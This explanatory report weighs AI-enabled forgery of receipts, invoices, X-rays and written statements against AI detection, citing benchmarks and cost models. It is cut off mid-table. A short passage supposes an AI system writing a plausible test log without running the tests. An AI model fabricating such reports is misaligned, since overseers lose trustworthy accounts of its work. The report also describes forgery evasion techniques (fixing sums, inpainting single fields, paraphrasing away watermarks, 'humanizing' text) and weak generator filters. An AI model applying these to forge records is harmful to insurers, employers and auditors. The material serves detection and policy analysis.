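# Does AI make forged records as cheap to detect as to forge?

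## What does it cost to forge a record, and what does it cost to catch one?

A record is a document or data entry offered as evidence that something happened, such as a receipt, a ledger entry, a trial dataset, or a log of a computer program's actions. Institutions depend on records because the people who make decisions rarely saw the events themselves. An insurer does not watch the garage repair the car, and a scientific journal does not repeat an experiment before publishing the results. A forged record is one that somebody made or altered to state something false.

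A convincing forgery used to take skill and hours of work, which gave some protection to everyone who relied on paperwork. Generative AI, software that produces text and images on request, has reduced the skill and time needed. The same software can check sums, compare documents and flag oddities, so it may have made forgeries easier to catch too. Whether easier detection makes up for easier forgery depends on what each side spends, what the forger stands to gain and how heavy the penalty is.

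### Why institutions trust records

US courts normally reject out-of-court statements as proof of what they assert, but they make an exception for business records. The legal commentary *§ 33.10 Business Records* attributes the exception to self-interest, since most businesses cannot operate for long without accurate records. The drafters of the federal rule also cited systematic checking, the habits of precision that come with regular entries, and the employee's duty to be accurate. These reasons assume that a record is a by-product of ordinary work, so that a false one takes extra effort and may conflict with other records.

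English law starts from a similar need. In their chapter *Forgery*, Ormerod and Laird (2021) quote the Law Commission, which recommended the present offence, on why society must rely on authentic documents "as authority for the truth of the statements which they contain".

*AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the US public company audit regulator, the PCAOB, ranks information from a knowledgeable independent source above information from inside the company, and originals above copies. The standard does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents. They take most documents as genuine and look harder when something seems wrong. A recent amendment tightens this default by requiring auditors to find out where the electronic documents that a company passes on to them came from (PCAOB, 2025). Auditors must also test whether the company modified those documents, or test its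 controls over them. The amendment applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

Much of commerce relies on the weaker kind of evidence in the audit ranking. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a note from the law firm Debevoise, points out that banks accept images of cheques, employers reimburse staff based on photographed receipts, and insurers pay claims based on pictures of damage.

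Universities and drug regulators also rely on laboratory notebooks, instrument files and trial datasets because repeating the work would cost too much. Someone who asks an AI system to run a long series of tests relies on its log for the same reason. If the system can write a plausible log without running the tests, the false log may take less computing than the true one.

*Moral Hazard with Counterfeit Signals* (Clausen, 2011) models an employer who cannot observe a worker's effort and pays based on evidence that the worker can fake. In the extreme case where faking is free and the fakes are perfect, the worker prefers faking under any contract. The employer foresees this and offers no contract, so the market fails completely even though nobody has committed fraud.

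A milder example from the same paper is closer to real institutions. Evidence comes in three kinds, A, B and C. A lazy worker always produces A, while a diligent one is equally likely to produce any of the three. Anyone holding an A can swap it for a counterfeit B at no cost, but nobody can fake a C. In the best contract without fraud, only C earns a premium. B pays no more than A, even though a genuine B proves effort. An honest worker with a real B loses out because the employer cannot tell it from a fake, so easy forgery reduces the value of genuine records too.

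Records keep part of their value when faking them has a cost. *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) shows that, for many kinds of falsification cost, the best contract that induces no falsification sets a payment that stays fixed over one range of reported figures and changes by less than the reported figure does over another.

### How far the cost of forging has fallen

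*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes a "cost collapse" in which jobs that once needed a graphic designer or a video editor now need a prompt, and the attacker can keep trying until the result looks right. ICAEW (2025), a professional body for chartered accountants, says receipts can be forged in seconds with free tools. It also reports that AppZen, an expense-software company, attributed about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted in September 2025 to AI, against none in 2024. That percentage covers only the fraud AppZen recognised, so it doesn't show how much AppZen missed or whether the total grew.

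Insurance Business' *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis* describes a case from the insurer Allianz in which someone copied a picture of a van from its owner's social media page, added an AI-generated crack to the bumper and claimed £1,000 for repairs that never happened. Zurich, another insurer, found AI-made supporting evidence in about one in five fake claims, according to TechRadar's *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'*. That figure covers only the fakes that Zurich found.

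The cost of forgery has fallen unevenly, though. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) reports that underground sellers of fake identity documents appear to rely mainly on ready-made templates and ordinary image editing, with generative AI in a minor role. Professionals already had cheap methods, so the larger change is probably for amateurs. Consistent with this, *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity-document fraud, observes that editing tools that take plain-language instructions make sophisticated manipulation possible for a wider range of attackers.

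### Machine-written, inconsistent and false

A record can be machine-written, inconsistent or false, and these three properties are easy to confuse. Machine-written records can be true, as a garage's computer-generated invoices usually are, and a person can invent a notebook by hand. A competent forgery can be consistent throughout. An inconsistency proves that at least one statement is wrong, but the cause may be a typing error, and the event may have happened just as claimed.

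Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense Receipts* (2026) surveyed 1,000 workers in the United States and 1,000 in the United Kingdom. Among the Americans, 19% said they had used AI to invent a purchase, 15% to inflate the price of a real one, and 6% to replace a lost receipt for a genuine purchase. Emburse sells expense software and has a commercial interest in a large total, so the 40% headline deserves some caution, but the breakdown is still useful. About one in seven of the people who admitted to making a receipt with AI had spent the money they claimed. A test for machine authorship would not distinguish them from the people who had bought nothing.

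The lost-receipt case also shows how the ordinary and legal senses of forgery differ. Under the *Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981*, a document is false if, for example, it purports to come from someone who did not make it. A home-made restaurant receipt is therefore false even if the dinner took place. Ormerod and Laird explain that a job applicant commits forgery if he writes himself a reference in his employer's name, but not if he lies about his qualifications in his own letter. Two officials of a football supporters' club who entered wrong sums in the club's own books had made inaccurate accounts rather than forged ones. That may be the separate offence of false accounting.

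An institution deciding whether to believe a record or pay out on it needs to know whether the event happened as stated. False entries in a genuine ledger therefore count as forged records here, but a true machine-drafted record does not. The replacement receipt is a borderline case because it is true about the purchase but false about who issued it.

### One invoice, four checks

A checker is the person, program or model that decides whether to trust a record. Suppose a van owner sends an insurer a photo of an invoice for $1,000, dated 14 March. It lists a bumper at $520, paint at $80 and five hours of labour at $80 an hour. The garage exists, but it never did the repair.

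The insurer might start with authorship detection, which uses style, statistics or image traces to assess whether a machine produced a record, not whether the record is true. If the detector flags a record, the insurer has little more than a reason to look closer, since an honest customer could have recreated a lost invoice. A forger who typed the invoice in ordinary office software might pass. When such warning signs suggest that a document may not be authentic, the PCAOB requires auditors to change their procedures or add new ones.

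An internal check uses only one document. Here $520 plus $80 plus five times $80 comes to $1,000, so the invoice passes. Auditors call this test recalculation. A computer can do it for almost nothing, and it catches careless forgers. Internal checks now matter more for identity documents because a fully generated card isn't made from a genuine one. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* explains that this weakens tests of holograms and surface texture, so the checker has to see whether the layout follows the official template and the fields agree with one another.

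Next the insurer reads the rest of the file, in which the van owner has also claimed for lost earnings and attached a delivery log that lists the van as 200 miles from the garage on 14 March. Comparing statements in two or more submitted records is a cross-record check. It requires a record set, which is a group of records about the same events that refer to one another, so that a false statement in one can conflict with another. An auditor who finds such a conflict must do whatever is necessary to resolve it. The check is weak here because the van owner supplied both documents and could have changed a date in either.

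Finally, a clerk looks up the garage's telephone number in a public directory, not on the invoice, and asks about the job. The garage has no record of it. This is outside confirmation, which means comparing a record with information held by someone the forger does not control, such as a bank or a registry. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a paper on synthetic images as evidence, recommends steps like this, such as confirming a notice with the institution that supposedly issued it. The paper also suggests checking a screenshot of a bank transfer against the ledger, which is either a cross-record check or outside confirmation, depending on who keeps the ledger.

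The checks differ in cost as much as in results. A computer can run the first three, and the PCAOB lists effective automation as one reason an auditor might examine every item instead of a sample. The telephone call takes the time of a clerk and someone at the garage, and it is useless if the garage's owner is part of the fraud.

### A simple cost model

Suppose a forger spends F to make a record, gains G if it passes, and pays a penalty P if the checker catches it. The record passes with probability q. The forger's expected profit is

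qG − (1 − q)P − F

and forging does not pay when this is zero or less, which means when

q ≤ (F + P) / (G + P).

The checker therefore has to catch at least a share (G − F) / (G + P) of forgeries. The following figures are illustrative, with G fixed at $1,000, the value of the van invoice.

| Penalty P | Cost of forging F | Highest q at which forging does not pay | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
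| $0 | $200 | 20% | 80% |
| $0 | $1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| $4,000 | $200 | 84% | 16% |
| $4,000 | $1 | about 80% | about 20% |

Without a penalty, cheap forgery is very hard to deter. The checker could once deter forgers while missing one forgery in five, but can now miss only one in a thousand. Even a 99% catch rate leaves the forger an average profit of $9 per attempt, and with no penalty he can make a great many attempts. With a $4,000 penalty, the fall in forging costs hardly matters, because the original $200 was a small part of what the forger risked.

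P has to be the penalty the forger expects. If the institution imposes the $4,000 penalty on only one in ten of the forgers it catches, P is $400, and at a forging cost of $1 the catch rate needed is 71%. An employer who rejects a dubious receipt and just asks for another has set P close to zero. For an AI system that fabricates a log, it is unclear what P would be, since the loss may fall on the company that runs it.

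The size of the gain matters too. LBC's *Bogus insurance claims worth £233m detected by Aviva in 2025* reports more than 18,400 suspect claims at the insurer Aviva, or roughly £12,700 each. For a gain of that size and no penalty, cutting the cost of forging from £200 to £1 raises the catch rate needed to make forgery unprofitable from 98.4% to 99.99%. The cost of forging was never much of a deterrent at that level. It mainly protected institutions against small frauds, which also least justify a telephone call to check.

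The model leaves out the checker's own costs. A 99.9% catch rate isn't worth the money if it requires phoning every garage in the country. The model also assumes the forger can't influence q, although a forger can raise it by running the same checks before submitting. Checking is also hard to sustain, because once it deters nearly everyone it finds almost nothing, and the institution will be tempted to stop paying for it.

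Accounting for the checker's side requires three measures. Recall is the share of forged records that a checker flags, shown in the table as the catch rate. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine records it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all submitted records that are forged. The model includes only recall, but the cost of false alarms also depends on the other two.

### What "restoring the balance" can mean

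The claim that AI checking restores the balance can mean at least three things:

- Checking a document costs no more than forging one.
- Forgery is unprofitable, because q is below the threshold in the model.
- The share of forgeries that get through is the same as before.

Equal cost is the easiest standard to meet and the least informative. If forging costs $1 and a $1 check catches 80% of forgeries, a forger who faces no penalty still makes $199 per attempt on average. An unchanged share of forgeries that get through is a better standard, but it ignores volume. If one forgery in five still gets through but cheap tools raise the number of attempts from 100 to 1,000, the institution accepts 200 forged records instead of 20.

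Banknotes show how far these measures can diverge. In *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, Quercioli and Smith (2015) used US Secret Service data on millions of fake notes to study what happened when scanners and colour printers made counterfeiting cheap. Among the fake $20 notes that reached the public, the digitally produced share rose from 14% in 1995 to 88% in 1998. Before the mid-1980s, the authorities seized about 90% of known counterfeit money before it circulated. By the 2000s, about 80% was reaching circulation, and Quercioli and Smith regard digital production as the main cause.

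On the third meaning, detection lost badly. Yet only about one US note in 10,000 was counterfeit, and the rate at which fakes turned up in circulation had risen by 75% since 1970, far less than the eightfold rise in the share getting through. Counterfeiters face a serious penalty, and the Secret Service estimates that close to 99% of counterfeiting arrests lead to conviction. Expense claimants seldom face anything similar, so the low rate of counterfeit notes should not reassure their employers much.

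The same paper gives an example of easy checking that reduced forgery. When Canada introduced multicoloured notes in the 1970s, which anyone could check at a glance, the rate of fakes in circulation temporarily fell by 93% to 99%, depending on the denomination.

Unprofitable forgery is the most useful of the three meanings for an institution that relies on an expert it cannot fully check, because it bears directly on whether the expert has a reason to forge. It also depends least on catching every forgery. With the $4,000 penalty in the table, a checker that misses nearly four forgeries in five still makes forgery unprofitable, provided the penalty is real.

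## Can AI catch a single forged document?

Suppose the insurer has only the photo of the garage invoice, with no delivery log to compare it with and nobody to phone. Whether forgery is profitable then depends on how often a checker can spot the fake from the image. In tests published in 2026, the best AI model caught nearly all the receipts that an image generator had made from scratch, apparently because the sums were wrong. Most models did much worse on other kinds of document, and both people and software often missed small changes to genuine documents.

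### Making the fake

In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) show how little work a forger has to do. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the text of a receipt, with a shop name and address, eight to ten items, sales tax and a total. They then gave the text to OpenAI's image generator, GPT-Image-1, and asked for a photograph of a paper receipt with creases and natural lighting. Neither step takes any design skill. A program can send both requests, so they could repeat the procedure to make 935 receipts across 159 categories of merchant.

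OpenAI's safeguards do little to prevent forgery. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* explains that GPT-4o attaches hidden data to each image, marking it as AI-generated. The recipient needs a special tool to read the mark, and a user may be able to remove it. OpenAI also filters requests, but ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports that the filters on a later generator, GPT-Image-2, blocked only about 10% of suspicious requests in one test.

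### Receipts that don't add up

Zhang and colleagues mixed their 935 generated receipts with 300 photographs of real ones from public collections. In February 2026 they showed them all to five multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Each model rated how realistic each receipt looked, checked the arithmetic, and judged whether the address, goods and date were plausible. It then classified the receipt as AI-generated or real.

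| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 0.975 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 0.890 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 0.685 |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 0.873 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 0.204 |
| People (inferred from ratings) | 77.0% | 12.0% | 0.852 |
| Calling every receipt AI-made | 100% | 100% | 0.862 |

The best model caught 909 of the 935 fakes and wrongly flagged 21 of the 300 real receipts. (The paper calls this model Claude Sonnet 4 but lists the technical identifier of the later Sonnet 4.6.) Grok 4 missed only one fake, because it flagged nearly every receipt. Llama 4 Scout accepted nearly every receipt as real. An employer who bought "AI checking" without asking which model it used could have ended up with any of these results.

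F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged receipts that really are AI-made. If TP is the number of fakes caught, FP the number of real receipts wrongly flagged and FN the number of fakes missed, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The best model scores 1,818 / (1,818 + 21 + 26), or 0.975, where a perfect checker scores 1. But the score depends on the mix of receipts. Three quarters of this set were fake, so a checker that calls every receipt AI-made already scores 0.862, and Grok 4's 0.873 is barely better. Few employers receive such a high share of fakes, so recall and the false-positive rate are safer guides to how a checker would perform in an expenses department.

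The human figures need more caution because the researchers didn't ask the 30 annotators to decide whether a receipt was AI-generated. Each annotator rated the appearance of about 100 receipts on a scale from 1 to 5, typically spending 14 seconds on each. The researchers counted an average score of 3 or less as a judgement of "AI". With the cut-off at 4, human recall would have been 93.1% and the false-positive rate 30.7%. The annotators' ratings separated real receipts from fakes by 1.87 points, a wider gap than any model's. Because their task was to judge appearance, they weren't adding up the items, and a clerk with a calculator and a few minutes might do considerably better.

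The sums on a generated receipt can be wrong because the image generator doesn't add up the items when it draws them. It learns from a huge number of pictures what receipts look like, and it draws digits much as it draws creases, as marks that plausibly belong in that place. Even when the text it receives contains the right total, the picture may show a different one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a receipt whose items come to $24.74 but whose printed subtotal is $24.99, an error that is easy to miss at a glance.

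Sonnet reported a wrong sum on 97.2% of the generated receipts, Gemini on 85.9% and Llama on 10.4%. Nobody independently added up the receipts, so a model that had already classified a receipt as fake might have listed errors that weren't there. Most of the errors are probably real, though, since image generators failed systematically at numbers in a large study that Zhang and colleagues cite. If so, an employer could catch many of these fakes without an advanced model, using a simple internal check like the one the van invoice passed.

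### If the forger corrects the sums

A forger can do the same addition. To estimate how much that would help, Zhang and colleagues kept the models' original verdicts but counted a fake as caught only if the model had a reason other than arithmetic to suspect it, either a realism rating of 2 or below or a factual problem such as an implausible address. Sonnet's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.918 and Gemini's from 0.890 to 0.840. GPT-5 Nano, which relied more on arithmetic, dropped from 0.685 to 0.518.

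Sonnet's F1 falls only slightly, but the model misses many more forgeries. On this set, a score of 0.918 means it misses between 124 and 142 fakes, compared with 26 before. Its recall would be about 86%.

The simulation is weaker evidence than a test on forgeries with correct sums would be, because the models had seen the wrong sums when they gave their other answers. A wrong total may have lowered a model's rating of the receipt's appearance or led it to examine the address more closely. A correct total might have made the same model more likely to judge the receipt genuine. The simulation could also underestimate detection, since the models might have caught some of the discarded cases from fainter visual clues. A forger careful enough to fix the total would probably also replace "Anytown, USA", an address that appeared on some of the generated receipts.

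The difference between 97% and 86% matters for small claims. If a fake $50 receipt costs $1 to make and the employer only rejects the fakes it catches, then under the cost model forging stops paying once the employer catches 98% of them. Sonnet's original recall comes close. At 86%, the forger makes about $6 per attempt on average. If the employer also imposes a $50 penalty, the catch rate needed drops to 49%, which GPT-5 Nano reached on the uncorrected receipts.

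### Changing one field in a genuine document

A forger can avoid most of these clues by starting with a real receipt. A generator that makes a whole page has to invent the address, lettering, shadows and figures, and may get any of them wrong. If the forger changes only the date, the shop still exists, the paper has real creases and the sums still work. Any trace of the forgery has to be in the altered field, which is usually tiny. *VeriOrigin* (2026) reports that the altered field took up a median of 0.8% of the page in 100 pairs of genuine and AI-altered documents.

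Traditional cut-and-paste edits tend to leave edges or mismatched texture, which forensic software looks for. With inpainting, an AI generator instead fills a selected area with new pixels that match the surrounding light and texture. For *When the Forger Is the Judge* (2026), Wu, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-Image-2 to alter totals, dates and transaction numbers in more than 3,000 documents. According to ChannelNews, people identified the fakes 50.1% of the time, no better than chance. Two forensic programs, TruFor and DocTamper, did only slightly better. GPT-Image-2 classified nearly 85% of its own forgeries as genuine, and more detailed instructions made its answers worse.

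Both this study and *GPT4o-Receipt* come from researchers linked to Scam AI, which sells detection systems for AI-driven fraud. So does *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026), in which none of the visual cues that three loan reviewers reported pointed to an actual edit. The company benefits if customers believe that people and ordinary software can't detect forgeries, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. However, the success of an off-the-shelf model on receipts does little to promote a specialist product.

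People seem to do much worse on edited documents than on the generated receipts, but the two studies used different generators and set different tasks. *Code-in-the-Loop Forensics* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison, though on general images, not documents. GPT-4.1 correctly identified 46.6% of wholly generated images but only 13.0% of edited ones. With forensic tools to analyse the pixels, it identified 65.7% of the edited images, but the share of genuine images it recognised as genuine fell from 95.9% to 70.4%.

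The most useful independent evidence on documents comes from *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Baidu and several Chinese universities. Their dataset, AIGDoc, contains about 27,000 documents made or edited by AI using 13 generation methods. They tested each detector on equal numbers of real and fake documents, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The best of nine existing detectors, PROBE, averaged 70.2% accuracy. A detector that Fu and colleagues trained on documents averaged 85.3%.

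Some generators were used both to create whole pages and to edit genuine ones. With Google's Nano-Banana-2, PROBE was right 63.9% of the time on whole pages but only 50.4% on edits, which is about as good as guessing. With ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, it was right about 99% of the time on both, so a local edit doesn't always hide the forgery. This may be because some editing models redraw the entire picture when asked to change one field, which leaves traces all over the page.

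Detection depends at least as much on which generator the forger chooses as on the size of the edit. Even the detector trained on documents scored only about 60% on Nano-Banana-2, for both whole pages and edits.

Fu and colleagues also studied why fake documents are harder to detect than fake photographs. They ran both kinds of image through the same generators and set each detector to pass 95% of genuine images. One of the stronger detectors, DDA, caught 72.7% of the fake photographs and 59.4% of the fake documents. They then examined 25 patches of each image and found that the evidence was concentrated in fewer places in documents than in photographs. For most detectors, it was strongest around dense text and weak in blank areas. Detectors commonly examine a patch from the middle of the image, which on an invoice may be mostly white space. Having a detector examine the densest text instead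 raised its average accuracy from 69.5% to 79.1%.

The results were worst for documents that had never been on paper. When Fu and colleagues edited electronic documents with Nano-Banana-2, PROBE was right 36.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and their own detector scored 50%. Many bank statements and receipts now arrive as electronic files, so insurers and lenders probably see such documents often.

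### Certificates, screenshots and other evidence

Receipts are unusually easy to check because they contain sums. In *SYNCRED-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of documents, including official notices, certificates, invoices, chat windows and exam papers. They made 600 fakes with GPT-Image-2 and collected 450 real images. Fifteen multimodal models caught 31.2% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 17.1% of the real images. When the researchers limited false alarms to at most 5% of the real images, the average share of fakes the models caught fell to 10.5%.

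As with the receipts, results varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 69.5% of the fakes with a false-positive rate of 4% or 5% (the paper gives both figures), while GPT-5.4 caught 11.5%. Hive, a commercial detector, did best, catching 75.2% with under 1% false positives. Twenty university students took a smaller version of the test, with five judging each image. Their majority verdict caught 63% of the fakes but also labelled 27% of the real images as fake.

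This test also included Sonnet 4.6, apparently the same model that did so well on *GPT4o-Receipt*. It caught 89% of the fakes in the category that includes receipts, invoices and certificates, but only 31% of fake app and web pages. Its recall over the whole set was 55.3%. The two studies used different prompts and generators, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that a checker's performance on receipts is a poor predictor of how it will handle a screenshot of a bank transfer.

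Detection also depends on how a fake seems to have reached the recipient. Opus 4.6 caught 82.2% of fakes that looked like clean digital originals but only 39.1% of those that looked like photographs of a screen. Glare and blur provide an innocent explanation for defects that might otherwise look suspicious. The models' explanations for accepting fakes often included orderly layouts and familiar screen designs, but these explanations may not reflect what drove the answers.

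Yang and colleagues acknowledge that *SYNCRED-Bench* counts every AI-made image as a fake, even if the information in it is true. An insurer therefore can't assume that a detector with 69.5% recall on AI-made images would catch 69.5% of false claims.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found a similar pattern in images that might serve as evidence in court. It used 200 real images and 1,200 fakes from six generators to test people and four multimodal models. People did slightly better than chance. The models were very good at recognizing real images but kept missing sophisticated fakes. Detection depended largely on which generator had made the fake.

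All these tests used generators that now have successors. OpenAI's safety document for the newer version, *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, measures how often the system produces prohibited images, not whether an insurer could recognise a forged invoice. Newer checkers have also come out, so the gap may have widened or narrowed.

### X-rays

A fake X-ray could support an injury claim or fill out a research dataset. An X-ray contains no total to recalculate, so an expert has to judge it by the anatomy and the texture of the image.

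Fake X-rays predate general-purpose image generators. In *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts*, researchers made fake knee X-rays with purpose-built neural networks, and 15 medical specialists told them from real ones with an average accuracy of 61%. By 2026, GPT-4o, a consumer product, could produce convincing X-rays of several body parts.

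Tordjman and colleagues (2026) tested these images in a study for the journal *Radiology*, showing 17 radiologists from six countries 264 images, half of them synthetic (Iversen, *Deepfake X-rays challenge radiologists and AI detection, study finds*, 2026). The researchers didn't mention the fakes at first, and only seven radiologists noticed that there were any (ReachMD, *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study*, 2026). After a warning, the radiologists were right 75% of the time on the GPT-4o images (95% confidence interval, 68% to 81%) and 70% of the time on a second set from RoentGen, a specialist generator of chest X-rays.

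Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so these experts had some ability to tell real images from fakes. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), from the society that publishes the journal, reports that years of experience made no difference, though specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists. Tordjman said that fake medical images often look "too perfect". Typical signs included overly smooth bones and unnatural symmetry.

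Among the AI models, GPT-4o correctly judged about 85% of the GPT-4o images and GPT-5 about 83%, compared with 59% for Llama 4 Maverick and 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None caught every fake. GPT-4o did much better on its own images than GPT-Image-2, which failed to recognise receipts it had edited. The fake X-rays were entirely synthetic, which may have made them easier to recognise, but the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

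AI or Not, a detection company, says its software caught 100% of the synthetic X-rays in a similar test and was 95% accurate overall. If half the images were fake, it would have wrongly flagged one genuine X-ray in ten. The company's announcement also says radiologists initially identified only 41% of the fakes. That seems to be a misreading, since 41% is the share of radiologists, seven out of 17, who noticed that fakes were present. When Yang and colleagues limited false positives to 5%, the company's detector caught 50.4% of the fake documents in *SYNCRED-Bench*.

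### Documents with built-in protection

Some documents are harder to fake because the issuer designed them that way. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* argues that people overestimate the danger to identity cards. The generators it tested could copy a card's general appearance but not its fine material and security features, and they often rendered lettering inconsistently. The study predates GPT-Image-2, however. A checker who can examine a card's security features has an advantage, but restaurant receipts and garage invoices have no such features.

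An issuer can also protect an ordinary document with an invisible watermark that an edit disturbs. In *VeriOrigin*'s test on 100 altered documents, software that looked for the damaged part of the watermark located the edited area with an F1 score of 0.955, calculated over pixels rather than documents, compared with 0.812 for an earlier watermarking method. That is impressive for edits that cover about 1% of a page, but the images were otherwise undamaged, and each genuine page was watermarked before the forger got it. A small garage has little reason to add a watermark, and until most garages do, a missing one is no reason to suspect an invoice.

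## Can a checker tell that a record was written by a machine?

Suppose the van owner also sends the insurer a typed account of the accident. It has no sums to recalculate and no shadows or paper texture to examine, so a checker can judge who wrote it only from the words. The same is true of a laboratory report or a reference letter. In 2025 and 2026, the best commercial detectors made very few errors on machine-written prose that nobody had altered. Most did worse once somebody had rewritten the text, and even with a correct verdict, the insurer may still not know whether the accident happened.

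### How text detectors work

To train a classifier, developers collect texts by people and texts by language models, then adjust a neural network until it can tell them apart. OpenAI made an early one by training a model called RoBERTa on the output of GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The best-known commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, were trained on very large collections that pair human texts with AI-written counterparts. A classifier may miss text from a language model released after its training, so its developers have to keep updating it.

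A likelihood test relies on the way language models work. They estimate the probability of each next token (a word or part of a word), and they usually rate machine-written text as more predictable than human prose. The standard measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, a language model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. Two free detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, use refined versions of this test. Formulaic human writing also has low perplexity, so the measure is less reliable for insurance claims and laboratory reports, where people use stock phrases.

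A watermark is a pattern that the developer of a language model builds into its output. In one common scheme, the software uses a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens before each word, and favours the green ones. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a checker who knows the rule can detect it by counting the green tokens. In one test, this method caught 99.8% of AI text, with 1% false positives. A forger can avoid the watermark by using a model that doesn't add one, or remove it by paraphrasing the text. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) reduced the detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7% by paraphrasing.

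### What the mathematics allows

In the same paper, Sadasivan and colleagues derive a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on how much machine writing differs from human writing, measured by the total variation distance, d. This is the largest gap, for any property a text may have (such as containing the word "furthermore"), between the share of machine texts with that property and the share of human texts with it. The distance is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

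Researchers measure a detector's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of machine texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged, at every detection threshold. The area equals the probability that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

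At any given threshold, getting flagged by the detector is itself a property of a text. The share of machine texts caught therefore can't exceed the false-positive rate by more than d. If the gap were d along the whole curve, the area would be 1/2 + d. But the share caught can't exceed 100% either, which cuts off a triangle of area d²/2. So

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2.

For d = 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, not much better than guessing. An insurer willing to wrongly flag 1% of human-written statements could catch at most 11% of machine-written ones. Catching 90% at the same false-positive rate would require a d of at least 0.89.

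Sadasivan and colleagues expected d to shrink as language models improved. They found that it did across four sizes of GPT-2, although they could only estimate d by sorting the vocabulary into five crude groups.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept this limit for a single text in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, but point out that a checker often has many texts from the same source. Someone investigating a social media account, for example, can read all its posts. Suppose machine texts have some property 10 percentage points more often than human texts do. The investigator can count the posts that have it and set a cut-off halfway between the numbers expected from a person and from a machine.

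Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, limits the chance that the count lands on the wrong side of the cut-off. With n samples, that chance is at most exp(−nd²/2). The total variation distance between a whole batch of n machine texts and a batch of n human texts is therefore at least

1 − 2exp(−nd²/2).

A difference of d = 0.1 is almost useless for judging one text, but with n = 1,000 texts the exponent is −5 and the combined distance is at least 0.987. The investigator would wrongly flag fewer than 0.7% of human accounts and miss fewer than 0.7% of machine ones.

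But the van owner has sent only one statement. Even with 100 samples, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Chakraborty and colleagues treat sentences as samples, so a long document helps. Sentences in one document are not independent, however, because they share a subject and an author, and the researchers find that the checker needs more samples when the samples are dependent.

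The argument also requires every sample to come from one unchanging source. The number of samples needed for the same guarantee grows as 1/d², so if a forger writes half the texts himself, d falls to 0.05 and the checker needs 4,000 samples, and if editing by hand cuts d to 0.01, the checker needs 100,000. The checker must also know which property to count, and when a forger varies his style between records, a property that exposes one text may be missing from the next. A drug regulator might hold thousands of entries from one laboratory, but an insurer rarely has more than a few pages from one claimant.

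### How current detectors perform

On unaltered text, the best detectors do far better than they could if d were only 0.1. Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) compared three commercial detectors with the RoBERTa classifier. The Decoder reports that on medium and long passages, Pangram almost never mistook human text for machine text or the reverse. GPTZero and OriginalityAI wrongly flagged at most 1% of longer human texts but struggled with very short ones. This matters for records because a log entry or expense explanation may be a single sentence. BFI's research brief on the same audit, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports that the free software wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text.

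Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three commercial detectors on 495 passages that people had written before ChatGPT came out. According to The Decoder, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages and Originality.ai flagged 19. Each detector missed at most 0.7% of the text that AI wrote from simple prompts. The detectors performed much worse when language models imitated a particular author's style.

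Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, examined about 50,000 peer reviews, which are experts' assessments of scientific papers. They used reviews from 2017 or earlier as human examples. They then had language models polish these reviews, expand their main points or write new reviews. The table shows the share of each kind that four of their five detectors labelled as AI-written.

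| Kind of review | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Human-written, polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| AI-written from a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% | 14.1% |
| Wholly AI-written (GPT-5 and four others) | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% | 21.6% |
| Wholly AI-written (GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 51.1% |
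| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, after "humanizing" | 44.6% | 86.7% | 0% | 0% |

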